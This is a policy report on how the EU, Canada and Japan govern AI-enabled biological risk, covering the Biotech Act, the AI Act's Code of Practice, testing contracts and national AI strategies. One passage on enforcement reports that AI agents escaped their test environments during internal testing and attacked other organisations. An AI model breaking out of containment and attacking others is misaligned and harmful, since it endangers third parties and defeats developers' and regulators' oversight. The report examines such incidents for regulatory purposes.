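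### What the advisory group could do about AI

The Commission would appoint up to 25 independent experts in biotechnology, biosecurity, biodefence and AI to the Advisory Group on Biosecurity. The group would closely resemble the permanent expert group on biosecurity and AI that the Centre for Future Generations and its partners had called for earlier in 2025.

Under Article 52, the group would monitor what AI models can do in biology and how risky they are throughout their life cycle, and would help prepare EU guidance for their developers. Its options for dealing with a dangerous model would depend on whether the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers that model.

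If the AI Act covers the model, the Advisory Group would inform the scientific panel that advises on that law. The panel could then send a formal warning, called a qualified alert, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models and has power over their developers.

If the AI Act doesn't cover the model, the Advisory Group would have to issue its own qualified alert to the Commission and the member states. The group could issue the alert collectively, or half of its members could do so on their own initiative. The alert would have to give the facts behind the concern and a point of contact for the model's developer. Under Article 53, the Commission and the member states would then have to take "appropriate measures to ensure a proper control of risks".

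The second route matters more for biological design tools, because most of them are not general-purpose models. But the proposal does not define an appropriate measure. The articles on the group give it no power to demand access to a model, test it or order a developer to withdraw it. The Commission and governments would have to rely on other laws for those powers. Even an order to withdraw a model would come too late if its weights had already been made public.

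The drafting also needs work. In the recitals, the introductory reasons for the law, the Commission uses "AI models in biological applications" for models that the AI Act does not cover, but Article 52 defines the same phrase by reference to models described in that Act. Article 53 also cites the wrong paragraph when it refers to the group's alerts. Lawmakers can easily correct the citation, but the definition needs more care because the group must know which route to follow before it can warn anyone.

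Article 53 would require the Commission to monitor the risks from these models and propose ways to reduce them, which could include regulation. For now, the makers of such tools would have a group of experts observing them and possibly some guidance, but no duty under these articles to assess their own models.

### Detection and biodefence projects

Articles 41 and 42, which cover defence against outbreaks and attacks, would let the Commission recognise certain projects as strategic. These projects would normally receive permits within eight months and have priority in other administrative procedures, and they could get special consideration for EU funding.

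Some projects would contribute to an EU Biothreat Radar, a system that would use methods such as metagenomic sequencing to detect new, unknown or engineered pathogens across borders. Others would build biodefence capabilities, including rapid production of diagnostic tests, treatments that work against many threats, and tools to detect genetic engineering and trace who carried it out. Projects that help prevent misuse would also qualify.

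Neither article provides a budget. Money could come from the European Competitiveness Fund, which the Commission has proposed for 2028–2034. Its planned section for health, biotechnology, agriculture and the bioeconomy would receive €20.4 billion, but governments and Parliament are still negotiating the overall budget, and biodefence would compete with many other uses. The Commission noted that national authorities could count some biodefence spending towards their defence targets, which might give finance ministries a reason to pay.

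### Weak points in the proposal

The Commission proposed the Act without a full impact assessment, the study it normally carries out to compare options and estimate costs. It said political urgency left no time for one. It also argued that many of the measures simplified existing rules, and that such changes typically have no viable alternatives.

That argument is reasonable for shorter clinical trial procedures. It is much weaker for DNA screening, where the Commission wants to create new duties and had alternatives, such as certifying suppliers or attaching conditions to research grants. The Commission promised a staff paper with the evidence and a cost-benefit analysis instead. It published an accompanying staff working document, *European Biotech Act* (2026), on 26 May 2026, more than five months after lawmakers received the proposal.

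Small suppliers could find the new duties expensive, since checking a customer's documents takes about as long for a company with five employees as for one with five hundred. The Commission argues that a common rule would help careful companies because their competitors would have to bear the same costs. The short list of products and the exemption for repeat customers should reduce the work. A company that sells only ordinary sequences would rarely need to investigate a customer, though it would still have to recognise orders for listed sequences.

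Timing is a more serious problem for suppliers. Under Article 67, the Act would enter into force 20 days after publication. The rules on misuse would apply immediately, while some changes to clinical trials would apply only after six or nine months. Suppliers would therefore have little time to install software or train staff, and they might have to comply before every member state had opened a contact point. A gradual start like the American one would have few drawbacks and might make the first checks more reliable.

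Imports would also be hard to control. Article 43 covers anyone who brings a listed product into the EU, so a European laboratory could not legally avoid the rule by ordering from abroad. A foreign company selling on the EU market would have to check its customers too. But inspectors cannot easily visit a supplier on another continent, and customs officers cannot tell a dangerous sequence from a harmless one by looking at the tube. Test purchases could expose a careless foreign supplier, but the articles on misuse do not require buyers to use approved suppliers. Such a requirement would give foreign companies a reason to prove that they screen.

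If the length threshold for listed sequences is high, short fragments go unchecked, and if it is low, staff must review many harmless matches. AI tools can also propose sequences that look unlike anything in nature, which software that searches for resemblance to known pathogens may not recognise. The Commission could respond by changing the thresholds and technical parameters in Annex I, and the Advisory Group would tell it when the list needed updating. Making these changes by delegated act is probably faster than amending a law, but could still take many months after the first warning.

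Article 44 would require customer checks only for listed products, so if a supplier's software failed to recognise a sequence, no one would have to check who the customer was. Requiring basic identity checks for every order would close this gap, but it would cost suppliers and ordinary customers more.

The Commission addresses dual-use research more in the proposal's explanatory recitals than in its articles. In Recital 98, it calls for a proportionate framework to limit the misuse of such research, including research on AI models. The articles on misuse regulate products, reports and inspections, but they don't require a university to review a risky experiment before it begins, or require a review of a design tool before its makers publish it.

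### Where the proposal stands

Under the ordinary legislative procedure, Parliament decides on the Act "on an equal footing with the Council", according to the European Parliament's *European Biotech Act*. Both can change the biosecurity articles, and both must agree on the same text before it can become law.

In mid-June 2026 Parliament was still preparing its first-reading position, according to the legislative tracker BILL's *European Biotech Act*. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported on 17 June that national ministers had agreed on a companion directive about genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs. That agreement did not settle the articles on synthetic DNA and AI models, which are in the similarly named regulation.

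The regulation was still a proposal on 7 October 2026, when a committee of Austria's Bundesrat, the upper house of its parliament, debated it. All parties welcomed the proposal's general aims, according to *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026), published by the press-release service OTS. One member opposed new bureaucratic hurdles, and another warned that faster procedures must not lead to lower standards. A third cited a joint opinion by Austria's federal states, which feared that the Commission was taking too much power from member states and regions. OTS reported no discussion of DNA screening, but the complaint about power could still affect screening, since the proposal would let the Commission decide which products are dangerous and monitor how national authorities enforce the rules.

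The EU does not meet the measure on binding synthesis screening, because a draft law does not count. If lawmakers adopted these articles unchanged, the EU would meet the measure for its whole market, including privately funded buyers, which neither the United States nor Britain does. The Advisory Group would probably also meet the measure on dedicated institutions, because Article 52 includes risks from AI models in the group's work. The Biotech Act would not meet the measure on legal duties for AI developers, which depends on the AI Act.

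The Commission also planned a second proposal in 2026 for biotechnology outside health. In April, Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) expected it later in the year and said it would focus on industrial biotechnology and biomanufacturing. The screening rules in the first proposal would apply to industrial companies even without the second law, because Article 43 covers anyone who buys a listed product.

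## The EU AI Act and biological risk from general-purpose models

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models create, which the EU takes to include help with biological weapons. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them since 2 August 2026. The EU therefore meets the measure on legal duties for AI developers, which neither the United States nor Britain meets at national level.

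### How a product law came to cover weapons

The EU AI Act (2024), like the proposed Biotech Act, rests on the EU's power over the single market. The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices, and placed the heaviest duties on the riskier uses. A chatbot has no single use, so it fitted this scheme badly. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024.

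The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models deals with "systemic risk" and does not mention pathogens. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because so many people use the models or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security or society. It must also be able to spread widely through products built on the models.

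The Act addresses weapons in Recital 110, which states that "international approaches" have identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, including the ways a model could lower the barriers to developing or using weapons. The words "international approaches" suggest that the EU took this concern from discussions elsewhere.

A recital guides how courts and officials read a law but creates no duty by itself. The European Commission has since given "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" as an example of a systemic risk, in a July 2025 press release quoted by the security association ASIS International.

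### Which models count

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In practice, the Commission looks for models that can generate language and were trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to its page *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

The duties on systemic risk apply only to models with "high-impact capabilities". Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were making at the time.

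A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The developer can then argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

Computing power is easy to measure, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. But it is only an indirect guide to biological risk. A smaller model trained heavily on virology papers might give better laboratory advice than a larger one trained on a broader mix of text. The Commission could designate the smaller model as posing systemic risk, but only after someone had noticed the risk.

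The threshold could also catch too many models. The independent experts who drafted the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice assumed that the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years, and asked the Commission to consider thresholds based on what models can do. The Act requires the Commission to update the figure when necessary, but it was still 10^25 after the amendments of July 2026.

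### The four duties

Article 55, on the *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, sets out four duties for developers:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise during development
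- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattack

The last duty matters for biology because someone who steals a model's weights can strip out its safeguards and run it privately.

Article 55 sets no limit on how much biological help a model may give. A developer can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice, at least until the EU publishes a formal standard. A developer that follows neither the code nor a standard must show the Commission that its own method is adequate.

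### What the Code of Practice requires on biological risk

The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, after independent experts spent nine months drafting it. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, was one of the chairs of its safety and security chapter. The Code is voluntary, but signatories can follow it to meet their legal duties.

Signatories must always assess four risks, whatever their own view of them: CBRN harm, loss of control over a model, large-scale hacking and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes both attacks and accidents in CBRN risk. The risk includes a model significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the harm they could do, so signatories have to consider how it could help both beginners and trained biologists.

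A signatory must complete a written safety framework at least two weeks before releasing a new model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. For biological risk, the framework must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached, and describe the safeguards that each tier would require.

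The company then develops scenarios in which someone might use the model to cause biological harm, and tests the model against them. It can use question sets, expert attempts to defeat the safeguards, or uplift studies with human participants. Its testers must be able to draw out the model's capabilities as well as a realistic attacker could, which usually means testing a version with few or no safeguards. The drafters suggested at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable.

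If the company judges the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced the risk and assessed the model again. It could filter training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or limit access to vetted users. By the release date it must normally send the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and includes the test results. It must update the report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable, unless the model has not changed or a stronger one will soon replace it.

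Two features weaken this procedure for biology in particular. Each company writes its own tiers and decides what counts as acceptable, so two companies could reach different conclusions from similar results. Companies may also redact the report where national security law requires it. Some of the most informative biological tests involve classified subjects, so an American developer might have to withhold the results that European officials most need.

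The deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the kind of harm:

| Harm linked to the model | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

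The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company can learn this quickly after a cyberattack, because it may hold logs of what its model did. After an outbreak, investigators might need months to find a culprit and longer to discover that the person had used a chatbot. A plot that police stopped before anybody was hurt would probably count as a near miss. A company may have to update its report on the model after a near miss, but near misses have no deadline of their own.

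OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the companies that have signed the Code, according to the news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers biological risk. Companies that refuse still have duties under Article 55, but the Commission then has to judge each company's own method of meeting them.

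### The Commission's powers and first requests

The amendments of July 2026 postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, but the duties on general-purpose models already applied, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Developers have extra time to make models released before August 2025 comply.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict its access to the European market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In extreme cases it can have a model withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

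The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Some recipients were Chinese.

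Over the summer, AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

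The Commission may open formal investigations into both companies in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which cites Bloomberg's anonymous sources. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. An investigation could test how far the Act applies inside a company, because the Act exempts some research activity and the attacks happened during internal testing. The answer would also matter for biological risk, since a company might use a very capable model in its own laboratories for months before releasing it.

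Biological risk has not been the main focus of the Commission's enforcement so far. Virkkunen said current risks were mainly in cybersecurity and described the use of powerful models to develop biological weapons as a more serious danger for the future, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

### The contract for biological tests

The Commission has hired outside specialists to help it judge companies' claims about biology. On 3 February 2026 FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, announced that it would lead a consortium on CBRN risk for the AI Office. Its partners are SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. Three subcontractors, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp, will contribute threat modelling, CBRN expertise and evaluation engineering.

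The contract lasts three years. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the consortium will hold workshops with the AI Office to develop risk scenarios and thresholds, and build evaluation tools with a standard way to report results. It will also test how far models could help someone obtain or use CBRN weapons, and brief the Commission on new models, incidents and safeguards.

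SecureBio will do much of the biological work. It will adapt existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for scenarios that current tests miss. It will also measure how human experts perform, so that officials can interpret a model's score, and build software to run the tests consistently, according to its announcement of the award (SecureBio 2026).

These tasks fill a gap in the Code, which requires signatories to set thresholds but gives no figures. If the AI Office adopts the consortium's thresholds, it can compare companies' own tiers with a common standard. The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, and is discussing them with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

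The EU partly meets the measure on state testing. It has a contractor with biological expertise and the legal power to test models, but the Commission reports only requesting information from the two leading developers.

The tender also provides public money specifically for AI-enabled CBRN risk. The CBRN part was worth €1.8 million of about €9 million for all six parts, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post urging safety organisations to bid. That is about €600,000 a year over three years for six organisations. Britain's latest funding for its AI Security Institute, which covers all kinds of risk, was £120 million. The EU therefore meets the measure on dedicated money only to a limited extent.

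### Design tools and open-weight models

Most biological design tools probably fall outside these duties. A model that predicts protein structures or writes DNA sequences performs a narrow range of tasks and does not generate language in the ordinary sense, so it does not meet the Commission's working test, regardless of how dangerous its designs might be. The Biotech Act's proposed advisory group on biosecurity would monitor such models, but that law is still a draft.

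A design tool can still matter under the Act if a general-purpose model uses it. The Code requires signatories to consider what software people may connect to their models and to test the models with similar tools. A company whose AI agent can run protein-design software should therefore assess what the two can do together, though the software's maker would have no such duty.

Developers that release models under an open licence can be exempt from some documentation duties, but not for models with systemic risk. A Chinese company that puts an open-weight model with systemic risk on the EU market has the same legal duties as OpenAI, whether or not it has signed the Code.

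The European Commission's powers are less effective on open models, because ordering a model's withdrawal does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Signatories to the Code must choose safeguards that suit the way they distribute the model and withstand attempts to remove them by further training, and the Code suggests delaying publication of the weights. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that people who modify a model become its provider only in exceptional cases, so someone who strips the safeguards from an open model and republishes it will usually have none of a provider's duties.

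The release of a strong open model, wherever its developer is based, also lowers the protection that the Code requires for weaker closed models. Signatories need not apply the Code's security measures to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little from it.

### How strong is the rule in practice?

As written, the Act goes further than any rule on AI and biology in force in the United States, Britain or China. Even California's law on catastrophic risks mainly requires disclosure, whereas the Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risk, and a regulator can check their work and punish them.

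The Code also turns practices that some companies had adopted voluntarily into a way of meeting a legal duty. A company whose model reaches a dangerous tier now risks breaking the law if it quietly drops its promise to add safeguards. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary published by AI Frontiers, predicted that the Code would probably move leading companies towards safer practices. The Code's own drafters called it the best framework of its kind in the world.

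Staffing is the most obvious weakness. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people days before the enforcement powers took effect. The Code's drafters had wanted 100 in that unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They compared the AI Office unfavourably with Britain's institute, which pays technical staff well above government rates and recruits them in person. The few European officials who understand both virology and machine learning may have to review long reports from several companies while handling the hacking cases.

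The effect of political pressure is harder to judge. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic could worsen relations. But the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different digital law in July 2026, which makes it less likely that officials would avoid cases against American companies altogether. A case about biological risk would be harder to prove than one about unfair treatment of competitors, because officials would have to show that a company's assessment was inadequate, probably without any actual harm to cite.

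The EU has a practical reason to rely on foreign expertise, since few organisations anywhere can write good biological tests for AI models. SecureBio also has a contract with the American government's testing centre, so European and American officials could end up using similar tests, which would make results easier to compare. But SecureBio has also done evaluation projects for leading AI companies and licensed tests to several of them, according to its review of 2025. If companies already use those tests while developing their models, the regulator learns less from a good result. New tests that the companies have not seen would help, and SecureBio's contract includes writing some.

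The AI Office is also looking for ways to learn more about what happens inside the companies. On 27 November it invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, independent specialists who would have access to a company's internal models, staff and records much as an employee does. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about who should judge the evaluators' qualifications and on what grounds a company could redact their findings. For biology, such access could reveal a model's abilities before release and show whether a company had set its own thresholds high for its own convenience.

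## Canada and Japan: pathogen rules and AI strategies

Canada and Japan both control dangerous pathogens by law, and both published new AI strategies in 2026. Canada's public health regulator warns laboratories that people could misuse AI to create biological weapons, but the national AI strategy doesn't mention this danger. Japan's AI plan mentions biological terrorism in only one item, which it assigns to the police. Neither country has a law like the EU AI Act that requires developers to assess the risk.

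### Licences for pathogens in Canada

Working with a regulated human pathogen or toxin in Canada generally requires a federal licence. The Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, passed in 2009, covers universities, hospitals and private companies, regardless of who funds the research. In this respect it is closer to China's Biosecurity Law than to the American policies on research funding. The Public Health Agency of Canada issues the licences and inspects laboratories. It shares responsibility for animal pathogens with the Canadian Food Inspection Agency under a separate law.

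Canada sorts microbes into four risk groups, and its licensing rules apply to groups 2, 3 and 4, which range from common causes of food poisoning to the Ebola virus. Regulators treat some of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins as "security sensitive" because someone could use them as weapons. People need a security clearance to work with these unsupervised.

A research organisation in Canada must have a plan for administrative oversight before it can get a licence. The plan sets out who is accountable for safety and security. The agency expects applicants to explain how they will identify, assess and reduce the risk of misuse throughout a project, but they can choose their own method. Canada therefore has a legal basis for reviewing dual-use research, which China's Biosecurity Law does not provide.

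The Act controls pathogens and toxins, so a company that builds a biological design tool without handling either needs no licence. The agency also cites genetic sequences as an example of material it does not regulate, although it notes that someone could use them to produce a regulated pathogen.

### The dual-use guideline of March 2026

On 31 March 2026 the two agencies published the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Risk management for dual-use potential in life science research* (2026), a 49-page guideline with no legal force. Canada's hierarchy of biosafety documents has laws at the top and guidance at the bottom, and the agency tells readers not to interpret this guideline as a set of requirements.

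Researchers work through a short decision tree. They ask whether the project might create, recreate or modify a microorganism or toxin and, if so, whether the result might have any of ten worrying qualities, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment. They also ask whether someone could misuse the project's information, technologies or products. If the result might have one of those qualities, or if misuse is possible, they consider whether a release could threaten public health, animals, plants, the environment, the economy or national security. If it could, the project has high dual-use potential. The agency recommends repeating the assessment as the work changes.

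The question about information matters most for AI, because a project could rate as high without producing a dangerous organism. The American policy of July 2026 mostly exempts purely computational work. The Canadian guideline is also limited, because the agency defines "research" as life-science research involving biological material. A group that only trains a model on published sequences could reasonably conclude that the guideline doesn't apply to it.

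The agency brings up AI at several points:

- Under equipment, it warns that people could misuse automated laboratory systems to produce or modify biological material quickly.
- Under information, it states that "AI algorithms could be misused to create bioweapons", and explains that software for understanding pathogens could also help someone design them.
- Under research activities, it warns that someone could use AI to alter the results of diagnostic tests.
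- Under likelihood, it asks whether AI could let a person with little training reproduce the work, make a fully equipped laboratory less necessary or shorten the time needed.

The last group of questions is about uplift, though the agency doesn't use the word. Canada meets the measure on official recognition with this guideline, which covers both main worries, that AI will help beginners and that it will help skilled designers. A Canadian reviewer can apply the agency's questions to a particular experiment.

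Some of the agency's advice is better suited to preventing accidents than misuse. To make a project safer, it suggests replacing experiments with computer simulation, along with suitable security measures. A simulation cannot infect a laboratory worker, but if it produces a design for a more dangerous organism, that design can still be stolen or published. The agency addresses this problem separately in its advice on protecting information, which suggests that organisations decide in advance what they will publish, consider leaving out sensitive details and alert journal editors to them.

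Each organisation also sets its own threshold for acceptable risk. The EU's Code of Practice lets AI companies do the same, but they must send their reasoning to a regulator. In Canada the regulator sees the general oversight plan, and the university decides whether a particular project is worth the risk.

### What the evaluators found

The Public Health Agency of Canada's internal *Evaluation of the Biosecurity Program 2019-2020 to 2024-2025* (2026) concluded that the rules dealt mainly with accidents and contained few security requirements, because deliberate misuse had seemed less of an immediate threat when the law was new.

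The evaluators found that this had changed. They described growing threats from insiders, dual-use research and new pathogens, made worse by weak computer security, advances in synthetic biology and "emerging technologies". The published summary does not mention AI. The programme had responded by adding security requirements for laboratories at the highest containment level and strengthening its checks on staff.

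The agency also did not have enough permanent funding. After COVID-19, public and private investment in vaccine and drug production brought more licence applications from large and high-risk facilities. The agency kept up largely by using temporary funding, which made it harder to recruit and keep qualified people. It had a backlog of risk assessments on pathogens and toxins and was late with guidelines. Its case management software had reached the end of its life. The evaluators also found too few biosecurity specialists in the agency, the rest of the government and the research sector.

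The agency classed 99% of the compliance problems it identified as minor, laboratories corrected them on time, and Canada scored well in international comparisons. But the 99% figure measures compliance with rules that the evaluators considered weak on security. Canadian laboratories are probably careful about accidents, but the figure is much weaker evidence of whether they could stop a determined insider.

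Managers accepted all the recommendations. They planned to pursue amendments to the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, with a planning package due in March 2026, and to recruit more security specialists to the agency's advisory committee. They made stabilizing core activities conditional on later policy and funding decisions. The published report does not specify what the amendments would change, and the agency redacted parts of the action plan.

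### Medical countermeasures as defence policy

Canada also sees defence as a reason to spend on biological threats. In February 2026 it released its first Defence Industrial Strategy. According to the law firm Torys (2026), the government wants to produce and stockpile more medical countermeasures at home, and notes that allies already treat them as a matter of national security.

Health Emergency Readiness Canada, an agency inside the industry department, oversees the country's biomanufacturing strategy. A new Life Science Fund will support the development and production of countermeasures with international partners. Recent changes to drug regulations also let companies bring emergency drugs into Canada for storage before the health department has approved them for sale. This could save time, since Canada had to write most of its COVID-19 emergency rules after the disease had arrived.

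Torys mentions no AI-related purpose for the fund or the agency, so Canada does not meet the measure on dedicated money through them.

### A search of "AI for All"

The Canadian government published its AI strategy, "AI for All", in June 2026, about two months after the dual-use guideline. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) runs to 50 pages and contains no mention of pathogens, biological weapons or CBRN threats. The passages that come closest are these:

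| Subject | What the government plans or describes | Connection with biological misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threats from advanced AI | Work with leading AI companies and foreign partners against "cyber and national security threats" | Possible, but only cyber threats are named |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million to track new risks, do research and evaluate models | Possible, but no biological tests are mentioned |
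| "Dual-use" technology | Favour it when investing in priority sectors | None: the term means civilian and military uses |
| Health and life sciences | C$200 million for a first "mission" to improve health, and C$200 million for two health data projects | None: only benefits are discussed |
| Invasive species | An AI system that helps farmers find and treat them | None: this is biosecurity in the farm sense |
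| Open-source AI | Lead an international effort to fund it and help Canadians use it | None: misuse of open models is not discussed |

The government gave no sign that it meant "national security threats" to include biological weapons, though a generous reading could include them. An official who wanted money for biological testing would have to justify the request without support from the strategy.

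The omission is odd. The government acknowledges that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. It also praises Yoshua Bengio's safety research organisation, LawZero, as one of the country's great assets, and Bengio led the International AI Safety Report, which covers biological weapons. Another part of the government had also just published a warning about AI-enabled biological risk.

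The most likely explanation is that "AI for All" is mainly a plan to persuade Canadians to use AI. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, and treats safety as a way to win the public's trust. The harms it discusses are ones people already face, such as deepfakes, fraud, biased decisions and the loss of private data. It promises new laws on privacy and online safety, and a certificate for trustworthy AI products.

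None of these would require developers to check whether their models help with weapons. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, an earlier bill to regulate AI, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Canada therefore doesn't meet the measure on legal duties for AI developers.

### Pathogens and the bioeconomy in Japan

Japan has more direct experience of attempted biological terrorism than Canada. In the early 1990s the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed. It then turned to the nerve agent sarin and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

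Japan controls pathogens mainly through its infectious disease law, which the legislature amended in 2006 to regulate who may hold them. The law sorts pathogens into four classes. Only laboratories that the government has designated may hold those in the highest class, such as the Ebola virus. Holding those in the second class, such as the anthrax bacterium, requires the health minister's permission. Holders of pathogens in the third class must notify the government, and holders of those in the lowest must meet standards for storage and use. Like the Canadian Act, the law applies regardless of who funds the work.

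These rules cover possession of listed organisms and toxins. They don't apply to a pathogen design on a computer until somebody makes something on the list.

Japan's biotechnology policy is chiefly about growth. Its bioeconomy strategy, revised in June 2024, aims for a market worth 100 trillion yen at home and abroad by 2030. The government also wants to promote AI for drug discovery, and the December 2025 draft of its first AI plan called for foundation models for the life sciences and for automated experiments. Japan's AI plan presents AI tools for biology and automated laboratories only as opportunities, while Canada's regulator lists both among the hazards that researchers should assess.

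The two policies are also separate. Ministries should coordinate the AI plan with other national plans, but the two examples it gives are plans for science and the digital society, not the bioeconomy strategy.

### Japan's AI plan and Claude Mythos

Japan passed its AI law in May 2025. It directs the government to promote AI and write a basic plan, and sets no fines for developers. The cabinet approved the first plan on 23 December 2025. Ishikawa, Sakurada and colleagues (2026), in *Japanese policy and regulatory developments*, write that the government saw slow adoption as the country's main weakness and wanted wider use of AI to produce data for better Japanese models. The government also planned to respond to risks, mostly by issuing guidelines and encouraging companies to act voluntarily.

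Japan's ministers intended to revise the AI plan every year, but they revised it after less than seven months, largely because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that appeared in April 2026. Anthropic says the model can find and exploit thousands of previously unknown software flaws with little human guidance, according to Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026).

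The government's response began in May with a package of cyber defence measures called Project YATA-Shield, which ministries adopted at their first joint meeting on AI-related cyber risks (Sakamaki, 2026, *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats*). The name is an English acronym that also refers to the Yata mirror, one of Japan's three imperial treasures. The mirror stands for seeing the threat accurately, according to a slide from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*.

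Under the package, the government would warn software makers and operators of essential services, start with the financial sector and then extend the work to others, train specialists and repair its own systems. According to the slide, Anthropic had limited Mythos to large technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure. By early June, the Japanese government and some banks also had access, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026).

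A draft of the new AI plan followed on 19 June, and the cabinet adopted the final version on 14 July. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, 2026) does not name Mythos, but *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (Jiji Press) linked the revision to the model's release. In the plan, ministers committed the government to using the most capable AI models to search its critical systems for flaws, a task that twelve government bodies share. They also promised to strengthen the country's AI Safety Institute, partly so that it can evaluate advanced models to deter threats to national security.

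### Does biology appear in the revised plan?

Japan's AI strategy refers to biological risk only once, through the "B" in "CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive). In the section on AI governance, the government undertakes to respond to cyberattacks that misuse AI, to fraud and other crimes, and to "various forms of terrorism including CBRNE terrorism". The National Police Agency leads this work, with help from the Cabinet Secretariat and the communications ministry. The health ministry, which administers the pathogen rules, has no role in it.

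The matching item in the December draft covered cyberattacks, fraud and other crimes but not CBRNE terrorism, so the government seems to have added that during revision. The only method the government offers is better handling of "AI-related cyber incidents", which would do little against someone who used a chatbot to plan a biological attack. The official translation doesn't make clear whether the government means terrorism that uses AI or terrorism in general.

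The first reading is more natural because the item is in a plan about AI, under a heading about AI's risks. On that reading, Japan narrowly meets the measure on official recognition. Japan has said more abroad. In 2023 it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies and led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Under the code, developers should consider how their systems could lower the barriers to biological and other weapons. Canada, another G7 member, also endorsed the code. Japan's government mentions the Hiroshima process several times in the revised plan, but only as diplomacy, and does not include the code's point about weapons in its domestic measures.

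Mythos led to quick action and biological risk did not, probably because the model could find faults in systems that Japanese ministries and banks ran themselves. They could use it to find and repair those faults before attackers did, so every ministry had something to do. Ministries have no similar task for AI-enabled biological risk. The evidence on uplift is disputed, the possible attacker is unknown, and DNA suppliers, foreign AI companies and laboratories would have to take the precautions. The sequence of events supports this explanation, though the government has not given it as a reason.

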